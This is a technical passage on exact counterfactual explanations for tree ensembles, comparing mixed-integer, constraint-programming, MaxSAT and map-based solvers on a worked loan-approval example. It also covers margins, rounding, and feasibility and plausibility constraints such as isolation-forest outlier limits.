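The program also has to make the leaves consistent. If tenure can run from 0 to 40, the thresholds at 6.5 and 8 cut this range into segments of length 6.5, 1.5 and 32. For each segment, OCEAN has a variable between 0 and 1 for the share that is filled, and the tenure is the total filled length. If the flow in any tree goes right at 8, the first two segments have to be full and at least a small share ε of the third has to be filled. If the flow goes left at 8, the third segment has to be empty. All trees share the same segments, so Tree 1 can't use a tenure of 9 while Tree 3 uses 2. For l1 distance, OCEAN adds a cut at the applicant's value, which makes the distance linear within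 each segment.

This design keeps the program small. For the Adult income dataset, OCEAN's constraints had 18,330 nonzero terms, compared with 163,605 in a reimplementation of the method by Cui and colleagues. At a tree depth of 8, the counts were 127,755 and 3.2 million. OCEAN took between 0.5 and 3 seconds per counterfactual on average, which was similar to or faster than Feature Tweaking. The older exact program exceeded a limit of 900 seconds on two of the eight datasets. With 500 trees, OCEAN took up to two minutes on the hardest cases, while the older exact methods were still running after five hours.

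### Constraint programming

Constraint programming works directly with variables that have short lists of possible values. In May 2026, Khouna and colleagues introduced CPCF, which gives every numerical feature one variable containing the number of the interval it lies in. For the lender, tenure and income can each be 0, 1 or 2. Every leaf has a yes-or-no variable, exactly one leaf per tree must be chosen, and choosing a leaf restricts the intervals. If the counterfactual lands in Tree 1's approving leaf, for example, tenure must be in interval 2. The distance comes from a table with one entry per interval:

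| Interval | Tenure | Cost | Income | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 6.5 | 0 | up to 45 | 0 |
| 1 | above 6.5, up to 8 | 0.125 | above 45, up to 60 | 0.16 |
| 2 | above 8 | 0.175 | above 60 | 0.31 |

The solver is fast because it uses propagation, which removes values that can no longer be part of a better solution. Suppose it has already found the counterfactual with an income of 61, at a distance of 0.31. A better solution must be closer than that, so the solver can delete income interval 2. Tree 3 can then vote to approve only if tenure is above 6.5. With tenure in interval 0, both Tree 1 and Tree 3 would vote to reject, so the solver can delete that value too. The remaining options are tenure interval 1, which also needs Tree 2's vote and is at a distance of 0.285, and tenure interval 2, at a distance of 0.175. Once the solver finds the second option, no closer one remains,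 so the search ends with a proof that 0.175 is the minimum distance.

### SAT and MaxSAT

A third family of methods expresses the problem entirely in true-or-false statements. MACE (Karimi et al., 2020) uses a solver to check whether any valid point lies within a given distance, then narrows the distance down until it reaches a chosen precision. For the lender, the solver finds a valid point within 0.25, none within 0.125, one within 0.1875, and so on towards 0.175. In Parmentier and Vidal's tests, the points MACE found were up to 1.2 times as far away as the optimum, and it ran out of time on four of the eight datasets.

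MaxSAT puts the distance into the problem itself. It distinguishes hard clauses, which must hold, from soft clauses, which the solver can violate at a price. Raevskaya and Lehtonen published a MaxSAT encoding for hard-voting forests in 2025. Its hard clauses require one leaf per tree, consistent thresholds and a majority for the desired class. Its soft clauses keep each feature on the applicant's side of each threshold. In the lender's case, there are four:

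| Soft clause | Price of violating it |
|---|---|
| tenure is at most 6.5 | 0.125 |
| tenure is at most 8 | 0.05 |
| income is at most 45 | 0.16 |
| income is at most 60 | 0.15 |

A tenure of 9 violates the first two clauses, for a penalty of 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.175. An income of 61 violates the last two, for a penalty of 0.31. The total penalty always equals the l1 distance, so the solution with the smallest total penalty is the minimum-norm counterfactual.

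True-or-false clauses work well for counting votes but badly for averaging probabilities, which takes many extra clauses to do arithmetic on long numbers. They also work well for categories, which need no thresholds. *Optimal counterfactual explanations for random forests with MaxSAT*, a thesis that Lehtonen advised, reports the best results on mostly categorical data.

### Which encoding is fastest

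Khouna and colleagues compared the four approaches on ten datasets, with 2,500 queries for each type of ensemble and a limit of 900 seconds per query. The standard ensemble had 100 trees of depth 5. MaxSAT was the fastest for hard-voting forests. For soft-voting forests and XGBoost, CPCF was the fastest, and MaxSAT solved too few queries within the time limit to be useful. Scikit-learn's random forest uses soft voting, meaning it averages the trees' probabilities, so most people who use that library would want CPCF.

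For soft-voting forests, CPCF's median time ranged from 1.4 seconds on a dataset about students to 11.6 seconds on Spambase, which has 57 numerical features. OCEAN took 2 to 12 times as long, depending on the dataset. Excluding the time spent setting up the program before the solver starts, the two were about equally fast, so OCEAN is a reasonable choice if a lender can set up the program once and reuse it for many applicants. Both can stop early and return the best point found so far, with a bound on how much closer the optimum could be, but CPCF usually reached a good point sooner.

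OCEAN's times in this study are several times longer than those Parmentier and Vidal reported in 2021. On Spambase, for example, the median was 62 seconds, while the earlier average was 2.7 seconds. The newer figures include set-up time, and Khouna and colleagues also set stricter numerical tolerances for the solver. Times from different papers are therefore a poor basis for choosing a method. Vidal helped develop both OCEAN and CPCF, so the study at least does not compare a group's own method with one developed entirely by outsiders.

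Khouna and colleagues summarised their results by fitting a small decision diagram that predicts the fastest method from the dataset and the ensemble. It was right in 88% of cases. It predicts that MaxSAT will be fastest for moderate-sized hard-voting forests and for some datasets with many ordinal features. MACE was the fastest in only one of 3,380 cases.

### Counterfactual maps

All these programs start again for every applicant, although the forest stays the same. Khouna and colleagues introduced the counterfactual map in February 2026 to do most of the computation once for all applicants. They first convert the forest into a set of boxes with one class each. To avoid listing every combination of intervals, they use an earlier algorithm that turns an ensemble into a single equivalent tree. They then put the boxes for each class into a KD-tree, an index that groups nearby boxes and stores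 a larger box around each group.

The distance to this larger box can't exceed the distance to any box inside it, so a search can skip whole groups. The lender's forest has three approval boxes after merging: tenure above 8; tenure above 6.5 and up to 8 with income above 45; and tenure up to 6.5 with income above 60. If the index groups the first two, the box around them covers every tenure above 6.5 and is 0.125 from the applicant. The third box is 0.31 away, so the search opens the group first and finds that its two boxes are at distances of 0.175 and 0.285. Because 0.31 is more than 0.175, the search stops without opening the third box, and the answer is still exact.

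Khouna and colleagues tested the map on five datasets, again with 100 trees of depth 5, and asked for 1,000 counterfactuals from each forest. They compared it with OCEAN and four heuristics. One of the heuristics, DiCE, tries sampled changes and treats the model as a black box. Another, EECE, improves on Feature Tweaking and falls back on live regions, which contain training data. The live-region search in the table considers only these regions. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the five datasets.

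| Method | Queries without a valid answer | Distance relative to optimum | Preparation (seconds) | 1,000 queries (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual map | 0% | 1.0 | 0.2–557 | 1.4–45 |
| OCEAN | 0% | 1.0 | 3–14 | 619–42,983 |
| Live-region search | 0% | 1.1–3.4 | 2–33 | 0.5–24 |
| EECE | 0% | 1.0–2.3 | 2–34 | 18–68 |
| DiCE | 1–17% | 1.0–4.8 | none listed | 866–1,951 |
| Feature Tweaking | 41–93% | 1.0–3.2 | none listed | 56–732 |

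Feature Tweaking looks much better here than in the 2021 tests, where it overshot by up to 31.7 times. The two studies used different datasets and code. The newer ratio also covers only queries with a valid answer, which are probably the easier ones. On the breast cancer data, for instance, the ratio of 1.6 covers just 7% of queries.

Whether a map is worth building depends on the number of queries. On the breast cancer data, the map took 557 seconds to build and then saved about 1.1 seconds per query compared with OCEAN, so it was faster overall after roughly 500 queries. On the diabetes data, where OCEAN took 43 seconds per query, the map was faster overall after 11. On the COMPAS reoffending data and the FICO credit data, it was faster from the first query.

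These two datasets have the most rows but only binary and categorical features, so their forests have few distinct thresholds. The diabetes dataset has 768 rows but eight numerical features, and its index took up 3.2 gigabytes. None of the five datasets has more than ten features before encoding, so the results don't show that a full map would be practical for a dataset like Spambase.

### Stopping the map early

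Building the full map takes longer as the forest grows. For the breast cancer data, it took almost two hours with 1,000 trees of depth 10. Khouna and colleagues therefore offer a budgeted version, which stops after determining the class of a fixed number of boxes, N.

To check whether the ensemble predicts one class throughout a box, the algorithm finds the leaf in each tree that is worst for that class, considering only leaves that inputs in the box can reach. It then adds up the class's leads over the other class at those leaves. If the total is positive, the ensemble predicts that class everywhere in the box. In the box with tenure above 8 and any income, for example, Trees 1 and 3 always approve, which counts as +1 each, and Tree 2 rejects at worst, which counts as −1. The total is +1, so every input in the box is approved and the algorithm doesn't need to split the box by income.

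When the budget runs out, some boxes may still be unsettled. Let U be the distance from the applicant to the nearest settled box with the desired class, and L the distance to the nearest unsettled box. The nearest point in that first box is valid, and any closer valid point must be in an unsettled box. So if U ≤ L, the point is optimal. Otherwise, it is at most U − L farther from the applicant than the optimal point is.

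Suppose the algorithm has settled two of the lender's boxes, the approval box above and the rejection box with tenure up to 6.5 and income up to 60. Then U is 0.175. The nearest unsettled box starts at a tenure of 7, so L is 0.125, and the best point found so far could be up to 0.05 farther away than the closest one. If the algorithm next settles the rejection box with tenure above 6.5 and up to 8 and income up to 45, L rises to 0.285, which is above U, so a tenure of 9 is optimal even though two boxes remain unsettled.

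With a budget of a million boxes, Khouna and colleagues' method proved its answer optimal for every query they tested. On the largest breast cancer forest, preparation time fell from 6,633 to 180 seconds. With only 10,000 boxes, the method proved at most 1% of its answers optimal on the diabetes data, and its answers were 1.7 to 1.8 times as far from the query as the optimum. The budgeted version can also be slower on easy data, because testing boxes takes time. For the largest FICO forest, it took 43 seconds to prepare, compared with 11 for the full map.

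### Searching for a small set of features

One can also ignore distance and ask which features have to change. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, start by letting every feature vary, then fix the features at their original values one by one. A feature stays fixed if a solver finds that the prediction can still change, and is freed again if not. The features left free at the end form a minimal set, meaning that changing only some of them could not change the prediction.

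For the lender's applicant, fixing age makes no difference. If the algorithm next fixes tenure at 2, an income above 60 still leads to approval, so tenure stays fixed and the answer is to change income alone. If it fixes income before tenure, the answer is to change tenure alone. Both sets are minimal, but the nearest counterfactual is 0.31 away when only income changes and 0.175 away when only tenure changes. Because the result depends on the order in which it fixes features, the method doesn't always find the minimum-norm counterfactual under l1 distance or the smallest possible number of features to change.

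A second pass determines which of the other features must keep their values. In the lender's case none do, because with a tenure of 9 the forest approves the applicant whatever their age and income. This is useful to an applicant whose income may change before they apply again.

Ignatiev and colleagues compared the method with three others on XGBoost models for 21 datasets. One of these, Growing Spheres, samples points at increasing distances from the input. To check the points the other methods returned, they ran the model on each one.

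| Method | Valid answers out of 3,755 | Features changed, mean (median) | Seconds, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal feature set | 3,755 | 1.97 (1) | 2.10 (0.50) |
| DiCE | 3,754 | 2.31 (2) | 0.48 (0.21) |
| Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.51 (3) | 5.52 (3.43) |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 3,461 | 20.59 (16) | 41.13 (23.99) |

DiCE did rather well here, running about four times as fast on average and changing only slightly more features. In 13% of cases, it changed fewer than the minimal set. However, it comes with no guarantee, and the table doesn't show how large the changes were. Wachter and colleagues' method did poorly, as expected of a method built for smooth models.

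In a separate test on the same models, Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list every closest point, measuring distance by the number of changed features. They treated values as the same if no tree separated them. In 428 cases, the search hadn't finished after five minutes. In the others, there were between 1 and 17,697 closest points, with a median of 19. Presenting one of them as "the" closest point leaves out many that are equally close. Ties should be rarer under l1, which also depends on the size of each change, but they still occur. For one patient in the breast cancer data, OCEAN changed five features and the counterfactual map changed four, and both answers had the optimal l1 distance of 8.

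### Margins, ties and rounding

An exact search can still return a point that the deployed model rejects, usually because the point lies so close to a threshold.

Tree 1 approves if tenure is above 8. The lender records tenure in whole years, so the smallest sufficient value is 9. If the lender recorded fractions of a year, there would be no smallest value. Tenures of 8.1, 8.01 and 8.001 would all be enough, and the distance would approach 0.15 without reaching it. The formula for the nearest point in a box returns a tenure of exactly 8, which Tree 1 rejects, so the programmer has to add a small margin. The margin must be smaller than the gap to the next threshold, or the point may skip the intended region and land in one with the wrong class.

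Libraries differ on which side of a split includes the threshold. Khouna and colleagues note that the intervals in a scikit-learn forest include their upper end, while those in XGBoost include their lower end. With a threshold of 8, a tenure of exactly 8 therefore counts as low in scikit-learn and as high in XGBoost. To cross the split, an increase in tenure must go slightly above 8 in scikit-learn but can stop at 8 in XGBoost, while a decrease can stop at 8 in scikit-learn but must go slightly below it in XGBoost.

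The class scores can tie as well. If a forast has an even number of trees, half may vote for each class, and the result then depends on the library's rule for ties. CRIL, the French laboratory that hosts the explanation library PyXAI, lists an example of a bug in PyXAI's tie-breaking rule that other researchers had reported. The simplest remedy is to require the desired class to win by a small margin. Khouna and colleagues set this margin to 10^−7 for both CPCF and OCEAN. OCEAN's original margin was 10^−4, which could exclude a valid point that wins by less.

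The search must also use the same voting rule as the forest. The library ocean-py grew out of OCEAN, and its manual, *Weighted MaxSAT Backend*, describes a hard_voting setting for forests that count votes. Without this setting, the search compares averaged class proportions, which would be wrong for the lender's forest because it counts votes.

Rounding can undo the change in prediction even if the search was correct. Suppose the solver returns a tenure of 8.0000001. Scikit-learn's trees convert inputs to 32-bit numbers, which rounds this value to 8, so Tree 1 rejects the applicant. If a letter rounds 8.004 to 8.0, Tree 1 also rejects an applicant who follows it exactly. Rounding away from the threshold, to 8.1, is safer but not always enough, because a forest may approve at 8.004 and reject again at 8.1.

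The programmer should therefore round the counterfactual to the values the applicant will see, then run the deployed model on them. If the prediction has changed back, the programmer can increase the margin and search again. The extra prediction takes almost no time compared with the search.

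## Why the closest point can have impossible values, and how constraints prevent it

The lender's search returned (22, 9, 30), a 22-year-old who would have started the job at 13. The calculation is correct, since the forest predicts approval for this point and for no closer one. The impossible combination comes from the way a forest divides feature space and from a search that minimises only distance.

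### Regions without data

A forest assigns a class to every region, including those that contain no data. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found that the number of regions passed a million after a handful of trees. They also counted the live regions, which contain at least one data point. Each data point lies in exactly one region, so there can't be more live regions than data points. The number of live regions reached this limit after a handful of trees, when nearly every live region held a single point. More trees create more regions without adding data. If a forest has a million regions and the dataset describes 45,000 people, at least 95% of the regions contain no data.

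The lender's forest has seven regions, and the four borrowers lie in four of them, so three are empty. The class of an empty region comes from splits that training chose to fit data elsewhere. For example, the forest approves anyone with a tenure of 7 or 8 and an income above 45 because Tree 2 approves high incomes and Tree 3 approves long tenures, even though none of the four borrowers has those values.

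Test accuracy does not reveal wrong predictions in regions with little or no data, because test cases rarely fall there. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) trained a random forest and a support vector classifier on a two-feature version of the iris flower data, and both had a test accuracy of 0.78. The forest had a small square of one class inside the region of another, and the support vector classifier had a large area of one class far from any training data. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) attributes misleading counterfactuals to overfitting and excessive generalisation. The forest's square looks like an example of overfitting, and the support vector classifier's large area looks like excessive generalisation.

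Such pockets do little harm to prediction but matter much more for counterfactuals, because a search that considers every region will return a point in a mislabelled pocket whenever that pocket is the nearest region with the desired class. On the iris data, Parmentier and Vidal's unconstrained search also found a counterfactual in a nearby low-density region, where the forest's choice of class was arbitrary.

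### One feature per split

The lender's impossible answer, (22, 9, 30), lies in the same region as P1, which has a tenure of 9 and an income of 42. That makes the region live, so empty regions do not explain why the answer is impossible.

Each split tests one feature, so a region contains every combination of values within its ranges, including impossible ones. P1's region has tenure above 8, income up to 45 and any age. It contains P1, who is 31, but also points with nine years of tenure and an age of 22 or 0. The boundary between possible and impossible combinations of age and tenure is a diagonal line, which a forest can only approximate with many small steps. Training chooses splits for how well they predict repayment, so it won't generally produce those steps.

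Minimising the distance makes the problem worse, because the nearest point has a long tenure like P1's but keeps the applicant's age. With continuous features, a point just past a threshold may also have a value that lies in a gap in the training data, because tree-growing algorithms usually place a threshold halfway between two neighbouring training values.

### Four faults and how to check for them

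A counterfactual can be valid and still have any of these faults:

| Fault | Example for the lender | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A value out of range or of the wrong type | a tenure of 8.3 on a form that asks for whole years | compare each value with the field's type, limits and list of options |
| An impossible combination | age 22 with a tenure of 9 | apply rules that link the features |
| An outlier | age 22, tenure 2 and an income of 61, if such people are rare | calculate an outlier score from cases in the desired class |
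| A change this person cannot make | age 25 with a tenure of 9, for this applicant | compare the counterfactual with the source instance |

A counterfactual is feasible if all its values are allowed and their combination is possible. It is plausible if it is not an outlier, and actionable if the person could reach it. Actionability depends on the source instance as well as the counterfactual. A 24-year-old with eight years in the job could reach (25, 9, 30) in a year, but the lender's applicant can never reach it.

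The programmer should also check the training data against the feasibility rules. All four of the lender's borrowers satisfy the rule that tenure is at most age minus 16. If many real borrowers broke this rule, either the rule or the records would be wrong.

### Counterfactuals unconnected to the data

Laugel and colleagues proposed a further check, which looks for isolated pockets. They call a counterfactual e justified if it is connected to a training example a that the model classifies correctly and puts in the same class as e. Connected means that there is a continuous path h with

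h(0) = a, h(1) = e and f(h(t)) = f(e) for every t between 0 and 1,

where f is the model. One can then move gradually from the real case to the counterfactual without the prediction ever changing. An unjustified counterfactual lies in a pocket that contains no correctly classified training example.

Their procedure treats the model as a black box, so it replaces the path with a chain of sampled points, each less than a small distance ε from the next. For a given input x, it works as follows:

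1. Find the nearest training example that the model correctly puts in another class.
2. Sample many points in the ball around x that just reaches this example, and keep those with the example's class.
3. Group the points that chains connect. The points in the example's own group are justified.
4. Widen the search to the next-nearest training example, and repeat until every remaining group either joins up with an example or stops growing.

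Laugel and colleagues ran this test on random forests of 200 trees for four datasets. Depending on the dataset, between 37% and 81% of test inputs had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The 81% was for data on reoffending, where on average 27% of the sampled counterfactuals around an input were unjustified. On Boston housing data, 63% of inputs had an unjustified counterfactual nearby with a forest and 29% with a support vector classifier, so the problem also affects other models but may be worse for forests.

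These percentages describe the area around an input, not the answers a search would return. In a second test, Laugel and colleagues ran three heuristic methods only on inputs for which more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the answers were justified, with at least 94% justified on the reoffending data. Most answers were therefore justified even for these high-risk inputs, though Laugel and colleagues present the results as a failure of the methods.

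None of the three methods finds the exact closest point. Growing Spheres, which looks for a point close to the input, had the lowest share of justified answers, or tied for the lowest, on every dataset. Laugel and colleagues suggest that the other two did better because they moved further from the input. If so, an exact search for the closest point would probably do no better than Growing Spheres.

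The check also misses impossible combinations. The point (22, 9, 30) describes a 22-year-old who started work at 13. A path from this point to P1 keeps tenure at 9 while age gradually rises to 31 and income to 42, and the forest approves every point along it. So if P1 repaid the loan, the 22-year-old is justified. All the lender's approval regions touch one another, so every other point the forest approves would also pass.

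### Adding rules to the lender's search

A rule about starting age removes the impossible answer. Suppose nobody can have started the job before 16, so that

tenure' ≤ age' − 16,

where the primes mark the counterfactual's values. A tenure of 9 now requires an age of at least 25. A stricter rule takes this applicant's own history into account, because tenure cannot grow faster than age:

tenure' − tenure ≤ age' − age.

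Each rule changes the l1 distance of the four routes to approval. The table gives these distances, with the age the applicant would need in brackets.

| Route | No rule | Started at 16 or later | Tenure rises no faster than age |
|---|---|---|---|
| tenure 9 | 0.175 (22) | 0.235 (25) | 0.315 (29) |
| tenure 7, income 46 | 0.285 (22) | 0.305 (23) | 0.385 (27) |
| income 61 | 0.31 (22) | 0.31 (22) | 0.31 (22) |
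| tenure 9, income 46 | 0.335 (22) | 0.395 (25) | 0.475 (29) |

With the rule about starting age, the answer is (25, 9, 30). Such a person could exist, but the applicant could not become that person, since someone with two years in the job at 22 will have at most five at 25. The answer could also mislead the applicant, because it includes a change of age only to satisfy the rule, and none of the trees tests age.

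With the rule about tenure and age, the closest option is to earn 61 instead of 30, at a distance of 0.31. Waiting seven years is almost as close, at 0.315, and would be closer if the lender divided income by 98 instead of 100. The increase in age accounts for 0.14 of the 0.315. Ageing takes no effort, so a lender could reasonably give increases in age a weight of zero. Waiting would then be much the closer option, at 0.175. Since 0.31 and 0.315 are so similar, the lender would do better to tell the applicant about both options.

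The rule about tenure and age makes the rule about starting age redundant for this applicant, who started the job at 20. But the inequality is still slightly too loose. It allows a tenure of 8 at age 29, which is impossible because the applicant would have a tenure of 9 after staying in the job for those seven years, and at most 7 after changing jobs. An exact version would need an either-or condition. The lender also has to state that age cannot fall, because the inequality allows a lower tenure together with a lower age.

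Adding a constraint can't bring the closest point nearer, and a set of constraints can exclude every valid point. Suppose the applicant can raise their income to at most 36 and needs the loan within two years. Their tenure can reach at most 4 by then, and the forest rejects everyone with a tenure of up to 4 and an income of up to 36. An exact solver would prove that no counterfactual meets these constraints, which is worth telling the applicant. If a heuristic found none, the lender couldn't tell whether one existed.

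### Constraints that a solver accepts

Parmentier and Vidal list the kinds of rule that fit into their mixed-integer program OCEAN. With the conditions on types, they cover most of what a lender is likely to need:

| Constraint | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | only listed values allowed | tenure in whole years |
| One-hot | the columns of a category add up to 1 | exactly one employment type |
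| Fixed | x'_k = x_k | sex stays the same |
| Monotonic | x'_k ≥ x_k | age cannot fall |
| Linear | A(x' − x) ≤ b | tenure rises no faster than age |
| Logical | x'_2 ≥ x'_1 for yes-or-no features | anyone with a mortgage owns a home |
| Resource | g(x') ≤ b | the applicant needs at most three years |

Trees test each column separately, so without the one-hot constraint, a solver could put someone in both the private and the public sector, or in neither, if that changed enough trees' votes to flip the prediction.

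Logical rules can also link categories. Suppose that category A or B of one feature requires category C or D of another. With a variable ν for each category, which is 1 if the counterfactual belongs to it and 0 otherwise, the rule is

ν_C + ν_D ≥ ν_A + ν_B.

The one-hot constraint keeps each side at 0 or 1, so if the counterfactual is in A or B, it also has to be in C or D.

Fixed and monotonic constraints only narrow the range of a single feature, so the formula for the nearest point in a box still works. A linear constraint links features, so their values have to be calculated together. In the lender's case, the nearest allowed age depends on the tenure. A mixed-integer solver already handles linear constraints, but a programmer who relies on the box formula has to replace it.

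Published benchmarks use few of these options. In their experiments, Parmentier and Vidal required only that age not decrease and sex not change, in datasets that included those features. Khouna and colleagues dropped both rules in their May 2026 comparison of exact solvers so that all methods searched the same unrestricted space.

### Penalising outliers

Rules of this kind exclude what is impossible, not what is rare. Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *DACE*, added a penalty for outliers to the distance. Their cost function is

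d_M(x, x')² + λ · q_k(x'),

where d_M is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features. The second term, q_k, is the local outlier factor. It compares how densely the data surround x' with how densely they surround its k nearest neighbours. A value near 1 means that x' is about as typical as its neighbours, and a much higher value means that it is an outlier. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

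This example calculates the local outlier factor with k = 1, using the approved borrowers P1, P2 and P3 as reference cases and the lender's l1 formula for distance. The point (22, 9, 30) is nearest to P1, at 0.30. P1's own nearest neighbour is P2, at 0.47. The method takes the larger of these two distances, 0.47, and divides it by the corresponding distance for P1, which is also 0.47. The local outlier factor is therefore 1, which rates the impossible applicant as typical as P1. Three borrowers are far too few to estimate a density, and a larger file might well show that the applicant is an outlier. But the formula does not distinguish impossible combinations from merely unusual ones.

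Kanamori and colleagues could not solve the problem with this cost function in a reasonable time, so they replaced the Mahalanobis term with an l1 version and set k to 1. The program must still identify the reference case nearest to x', which it does by comparing every pair, using N² constraints for N reference cases. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling* (Nguyen Thanh, Giang Thi Thu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 2N, so 20 reference cases need 40 constraints instead of 400. It introduces one variable for the smallest distance, which must be no larger than the distance to any case and no smaller than the distance to the selected case.

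On forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 6, this cut the average time over ten rejected applicants from 1,115 to 243 seconds for the HELOC home-loan data, and from 60 to 36 seconds for the German Credit data. Four minutes per applicant is still slow, and the estimate of what is typical used just 20 cases from a dataset of 10,459. Nguyen Thanh and colleagues reported results with up to 200 reference cases only for linear models. Lucic and Haned could not run DACE in several settings, so they could compare it with their own method, FOCUS, on only six models.

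With a penalty, the solver can also return an outlier if the point is close enough to make up for the penalty, and the result depends on λ. Nguyen Thanh and colleagues used 0.01 for one dataset and 1.0 for the other. Lucic and Haned tried five values from 0.001 to 1.0, looking for one that gave short distances and many counterfactuals. A lender can't tell from either choice of λ how unusual a counterfactual may be.

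### The isolation-forest constraint

Parmentier and Vidal instead set a limit on the outlier score from an isolation forest, an outlier detector made of random trees. Each tree splits its sample on random features at random thresholds until the cases are separated. Outliers tend to be alone after few splits, so they end up in shallow leaves. A point's average leaf depth across the trees therefore measures how typical it is.

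They trained the isolation forest on examples of the desired class only, and required that

Σ_t Σ_v d_tv · y_tv ≥ δ · T,

where d_tv is the depth of leaf v in isolation tree t, y_tv is 1 if the counterfactual reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise, and T is the number of isolation trees. They chose the threshold δ so that 10% of the training data would count as outliers. The counterfactual then has to resemble the other 90%. The method suits this problem because an isolation forest is itself a tree ensemble. The solver picks one leaf in each isolation tree, just as it does in the forest it is explaining, and both sets of leaves have to allow the same feature values.

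The lender's three approved borrowers show how the score works. Every isolation tree first separates one borrower from the other two, at depth 1, and then separates those two, at depth 2. P3, with an age of 45, a tenure of 15 and an income of 70, is the easiest to separate. A random threshold on age isolates P3 if it falls between 31 and 45, which is 14 of the 19 years between the youngest and oldest borrower. The corresponding shares are 6 of 12 for tenure and 6 of 28 for income. The average of the three is 48%, which gives P3 a mean depth of 1.52. The same calculation works for points that are not in the data:

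| Point | Chance of ending at depth 1 | Mean depth |
|---|---|---|
| P1 (31, 9, 42) | 26% | 1.74 |
| P2 (26, 3, 64) | 25% | 1.75 |
| P3 (45, 15, 70) | 48% | 1.52 |
| (22, 9, 30) | 35% | 1.65 |
| (22, 2, 61) | 29% | 1.71 |

The impossible applicant, a 22-year-old with nine years in the job, looks more typical than P3, a real borrower. Any threshold that admits all three borrowers would therefore also admit the impossible applicant.

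More data would help, but the weakness comes from how isolation trees split the data. They also test one feature at a time and place thresholds only between values that occur in the data. Suppose a split on tenure has left a group of borrowers with long tenure, all aged 31 or over. No later split in that group can separate a 22-year-old from its youngest member, so both get the same depth. A lender who uses an isolation forest still needs the rule about tenure and age.

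### How often the closest point is plausible

Two studies measured how many minimum-norm counterfactuals pass this test when the search does not require it. Parmentier and Vidal used 20 rejected test cases from each of eight datasets. Khouna and colleagues repeated the measurement on the same eight datasets and two more, and the table gives their figures for CPCF, their constraint-programming method.

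| Dataset | Plausible without the constraint, 2021 | Plausible without the constraint, 2026 | Mean cost without and with the constraint, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 55% | 96% | 0.21 → 0.40 |
| Credit card | 0% | 70% | 0.03 → 0.56 |
| COMPAS | 25% | 82% | 0.12 → 0.57 |
| German Credit | 25% | 68% | 0.09 → 1.13 |
| Online news | 100% | 82% | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| Phishing | 35% | 80% | 0.78 → 2.40 |
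| Spambase | 100% | 50% | 0.02 → 0.02 |
| Students | 40% | 90% | 1.18 → 1.63 |
| Breast cancer | – | 22% | – |
| Seeds | – | 18% | – |

The differences are too large to be due to chance, even with 20 cases per dataset. If 70% of the credit-card counterfactuals were plausible, a sample of 20 would almost always contain at least one plausible case. But the two studies measured different things.

They did not use the same outlier score. In 2021, the isolation trees stopped at depth 5, and a leaf at that depth counted as 5 whether it held one training case or fifty. A crowded leaf would have needed many more splits to separate its cases, so the standard score adds a correction for the number of cases m in the leaf:

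c(m) = 2 ln(m − 1) + 2γ − 2(m − 1)/m,

where γ is about 0.577 and m is greater than 2. Khouna and colleagues included this correction. A leaf at depth 5 with fifty cases then counts as about 12, while one with a single case still counts as 5. The corrected score can tell a dense area from a sparse one at the bottom of the tree, which the earlier score could not.

Parmentier and Vidal started from test cases with the unfavourable prediction and always looked for counterfactuals with the favourable one. Khouna and colleagues instead drew their inputs from the forest's training data and looked for counterfactuals in either direction. The direction affects which points count as outliers, because each class has its own isolation forest. Khouna and colleagues also left out the rules on age and sex.

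Feature types may explain part of the change for the credit-card data. The 2021 paper lists 11 of the features as numerical, and the 2026 paper lists 11 as ordinal, which means they can take only certain values. If the earlier search treated these features as continuous, it could have stopped just past a threshold, at a value that no customer has.

The figures for Spambase and the online news data instead fell from 100% to 50% and 82%, respectively. In 2021, the counterfactuals for these datasets were very close to their inputs, with a mean cost of 0.02 or less. A counterfactual that close is plausible mainly if the input already resembles the desired class, so the result depends heavily on which inputs the researchers pick.

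Nobody has run the same inputs through both set-ups, so how much each difference contributed is unknown. The 2026 figures are probably the better guide to the standard outlier score, but a lender with a one-way decision and its own rules should measure the share on its own rejected applicants.

With the constraint, every counterfactual in both studies was plausible. This was guaranteed, because the same isolation forest constrained the counterfactuals and measured their plausibility. The result shows that the solvers work, but not that a loan officer would find the counterfactuals realistic.

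The constraint also slows the search. In 2021 tests, it roughly doubled OCEAN's average time, to between 0.9 and 4.4 seconds. In 2026 tests, it made CPCF's median time 2.4 to 11 times as long, raising it to between 9 and 43 seconds, but CPCF was still faster than OCEAN on every dataset.

### Whether a cheap implausible answer is a bargain

On the credit-card data, the constraint raised the mean cost nearly 19-fold, from 0.03 to 0.56. Parmentier and Vidal reject the idea of a trade-off between cost and plausibility. They argue that the lower cost of a misleading target is no advantage, because pursuing that target does not necessarily help anyone reach a goal and may cause further losses.

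The lender's applicant is an example of this. Without constraints, the closest point that gets approved is 0.175 away and requires seven more years in the job. The applicant would also be seven years older by then, which increases the distance to 0.315. Raising their income is slightly closer, at 0.31, so the unconstrained answer would have led them to choose the farther option. They would still get the loan, because this forest doesn't use age. If it did, it might reject them at 29.

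The argument for constraints is strongest for impossible combinations and for changes the person cannot make, and weaker for outliers. With the threshold at 10%, about a tenth of the people used to define "typical" would count as outliers, although they exist and belong to the desired class. An applicant with an unusual career may have a short, realistic route to approval that passes close to one of these people. The isolation-forest constraint would exclude that route and might require changes to features unrelated to the decision. It therefore makes sense to enforce the feasibility and actionability rules strictly, but to try several outlier thresholds.

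A more basic objection is that constraints exclude only the impossible values that someone thought to write a rule for. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada accept that simple constraints are useful, such as keeping a pixel's brightness between 0 and 1, but consider them insufficient to describe realistic cases. Describing those would require estimating the density of the data, which is very hard with many features. The number of possible relations is also daunting, since the 57 features of Spambase form 1,596 pairs and some relations involve three or more features.

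Rules also go out of date. If the lender added years of full-time education to its form, the existing rules would allow a 29-year-old with nine years in the job and 20 years of education, who would have had to start school at birth. An outlier score might catch this case without a new rule, but it might also miss it, as the example of (22, 9, 30) shows.

Laugel and colleagues concluded that using training examples seems necessary until better methods exist, although someone explaining a black-box model does not always have those examples. If the lender's records are correct, a real borrower's age, tenure and education are consistent with one another, even if no one wrote a rule about them.

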